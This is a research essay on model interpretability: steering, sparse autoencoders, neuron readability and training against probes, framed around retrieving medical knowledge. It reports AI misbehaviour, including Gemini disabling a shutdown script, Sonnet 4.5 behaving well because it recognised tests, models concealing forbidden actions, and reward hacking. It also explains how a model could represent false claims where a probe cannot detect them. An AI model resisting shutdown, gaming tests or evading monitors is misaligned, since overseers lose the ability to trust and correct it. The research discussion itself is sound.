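After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model began its answer. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens vectors for such words. In the bug test, this raised the trained model's score from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the original model's 0.25, which did not change. In the role-plays, it raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so these concepts explain only part of the improvement that training produced there.

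Of these methods, this one has come closest to getting a model to apply something it already has. The trained model acted on principles that were not in the test prompts, and the experimenters could identify the concepts responsible. But honesty is a general disposition relevant to nearly every task, whereas a doctor needs the model to select one fact out of millions. A medical version might interrupt the model halfway through a case and train it to state which of the patient's drugs interact. Nobody has shown that this would make it consider interactions in other cases without being asked, or recall interactions that the training never mentioned. Someone would also have to check the reflections, since a model trained on false ones might apply them just as consistently.

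## How far researchers expect looking inside to get

Steering and editing have so far done little to improve models' answers to medical questions, and researchers disagree about how much more to expect from work on models' internals. To reverse engineer a model completely, researchers would have to explain every step it takes from text to answer, so that someone could trace its advice on smoking in pregnancy back to the weights behind it. Two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, no longer treat complete reverse engineering as their main aim.

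### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, that of large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. Near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach to them, though they can't rule it out and don't want everyone to stop trying.

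They advise researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, then measure progress towards it with a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models. For the medical problem, a proxy task might be to recover facts that a model has stored but cannot recall. Success would be better evidence of progress than an accurate reconstruction of the activations.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers partly corrected for this with a simple kind of steering, which Nanda (2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. They recorded the model's activations for prompts that described the conversation as a test and for prompts that described it as real use,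 then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time, though the true rate may be different because the correction was only partial. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite years of work on them.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first six months, it mostly improved how accurately they reconstructed activations and learned little about whether they were useful. It then tried them on actual tasks. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features mostly did not perform better on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's expectations. The features did reveal things nobody had been looking for, including signals for whether a model has learned facts about a particular person or thing.

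Sometimes the team could explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of math problems and was warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

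The team therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompts. By that standard, steering would rarely be the first choice for improving a diagnosis, because Liu got a much larger gain by taking the most common of ten answers.

Nanda still sees value in reading models' internals, but he hopes for less from it than he once did. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. This may be enough to catch a model that often deceives people, but it could miss a patient's rare disease that appears in the activations only once.

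### Anthropic's turn to near-term safety

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team used to concentrate on breaking models into understandable components and explaining how these work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason to look inside models is that people may learn less than before from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also need to find out what led Claude and other AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. A model's activations may contain evidence that its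 written reasoning leaves out.

The team aims to detect misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and do basic research on how models think and generalise. Making expert knowledge available on demand is not one of its stated aims.

Some of the tools used to monitor models could also help retrieve their knowledge. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. But these monitors look for a few concepts that people can name in advance, and need to detect them only when they affect what the model is doing. A doctor may need any one of millions of facts, including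 ones the model has not retrieved. Better monitoring would help her only if researchers also found a way to bring those facts into the activations.

### The case for full understanding

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still hoped that people would understand the inner workings of AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. A few days after the Google DeepMind team announced its change, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argued for continuing to aim at full understanding. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares partial methods to looking for a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time. A debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program while it runs, can immediately show them that many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future systems to be very different from today's, so a method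 that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards fully understanding a model. For example, they can replace the model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and check whether it still works as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

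Gao's team has made progress on small models. In 2022, other researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, but it does this by training new models from scratch to be easier to understand. The next goal Gao mentions is a fully understandable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Nobody has shown that such an explanation is possible for a model that knows as much medicine as GPT-3 did.

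In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI acknowledges that reverse engineering models has been less immediately useful than reading their written reasoning. The company still pursues reverse engineering because written reasoning may become less informative over time.

One reply to Gao argues that full human understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Being certain of the answer to even one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that people probably can't explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough to grasp it. This bears on Cotra's question of how to tell whether a model is doing its best. If a model says that two drugs are safe together, a partial explanation could reveal stored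 evidence of a danger, but someone would have to check all the weights to be certain that there is none.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic recalled that MIRI and a few others had once worked towards fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence, but said that Yudkowsky and various others no longer think such progress is plausible. This account of Yudkowsky's view is second-hand, and it concerns intelligence in general, so it does not show what he now expects from probes or natural language autoencoders. The critic disagreed with him, but also complained that many safety researchers now settle for small reductions in risk. Another participant replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps.

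### Whether useful models require it

Training and prompting have been enough to make models much more useful. Medprompt, thinking and reinforcement learning all helped models answer more questions correctly, and none required knowing where the facts were stored. A patient who only wants better advice may therefore not need anyone to understand how the model works.

Some sceptics doubt that research on internals helps to improve models at all. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts replies that studies of how attention works have led to many fundamental improvements. Much of this work was informal analysis, less structured than is common in interpretability research, and he wants more methods that lead clearly from analysis to a better model. Counterfactual reflection training is a recent example of such a method, because findings about the J-space suggested a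 way to make a model more honest.

Methods that don't look inside a model help less when nobody can check its answer, as with a drug interaction that no doctor has noticed. So the strongest remaining reason to look inside is to supervise models in such cases, more than to raise their average score.

### Whether stronger models are easier to read

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

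In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a mistake. He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. When he and others first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

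Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied. He reports results similar to Qwen's in models with up to trillions of parameters, which suggests that size alone does not make neurons unreadable.

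The two language-model figures are not directly comparable, because researchers now have better tools and different models. Cammarata also acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and "do it yourself" during training. Whether that is one job or three is partly a matter of definition. Still, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, also reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

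In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. If this also holds for medicine, a model's knowledge of ampicillin may be spread across many neurons that people can still interpret one by one.

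Researchers can understand single neurons without understanding what a model does with millions of them. The newest models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, its behaviour in them was a worse guide to how it would act elsewhere. So even if single neurons are getting easier to read, it may be getting harder to learn what models are doing from their behaviour and written reasoning. This makes tools for reading activations more valuable, but they may not keep up.

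### Concepts that people lack

In 2021, Cotra doubted whether such tools would work when a model uses concepts that people don't have. Nanda, of the Google DeepMind team, found that simple probes and steering vectors beat sparse autoencoders when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, but that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected. This offers some hope, because the more elaborate methods may be most useful in the situation Cotra described.

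Someone still has to interpret what researchers find inside a model. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" to the output for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John". If such a description can miss a familiar word, it could also miss the role of a neuron that responds to an unknown sign of disease.

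The difficulty depends on what is new. An undiscovered drug interaction might be an unfamiliar link between familiar concepts, such as two drugs and internal bleeding. If a tool revealed that link, people could understand it and then test it on patients' records. An unnamed pattern in blood tests would be harder, because the J-lens can show only words from the model's vocabulary and a natural language autoencoder would have to describe the pattern in existing terms.

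It is also hard to test whether a method can find something new. Researchers usually try these methods on secrets they have planted in a model or on concepts they already know, because otherwise they could not check the results. Success on such tests is encouraging but gives only indirect evidence about whether the methods can find knowledge that no person has.

### Training against the readout

Even a reliable tool may stop working if developers train a model to satisfy it. Suppose they have a probe that gives a probability p(h) that the activations h represent a false medical claim. They could add this to the quantity that training minimises:

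total loss = ordinary training loss + λ · p(h),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can lower p(h) by making fewer false claims. It can also lower p(h) by representing false claims in a way the probe does not detect, and the formula rewards both changes equally. A linear probe reads only one direction in the activations, and Ying and colleagues found five truth directions at right angles to one another, so a model might still represent the difference between true and false claims somewhere the probe does not look.

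Written reasoning carries the same risk. According to Frontier Voices, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in October 2025 that the company leaves parts of its models' reasoning unsupervised to keep it informative. ChatGPT shows users only a summary, because feedback on the full reasoning could influence what models write there. Pachocki called this approach "somewhat fragile".

In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that tools for reading a system's thoughts could provide a few warnings, but he expected the warnings to stop once a system was capable enough to hide its thoughts from the tools. That could happen even if nobody deliberately trained the system against a probe. Hubinger thought that people would already have lost if a model was trying to deceive their tools, and he wanted to use the tools earlier, to understand how training might produce such a model.

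In the discussion of Gao's post, one supporter of ambitious interpretability suggested that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade, because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of penalising its signal. This is plausible, but nobody yet understands a large model well enough to test it. The same commenter thought that using a signal to compare ways of training a model would spoil the signal more slowly than training against it directly. A developer with a probe for false medical claims could also keep the probe out of training and use it to choose which answers doctors should review. The doctors' corrections could still influence later training, but the model would not be rewarded just for satisfying the probe.
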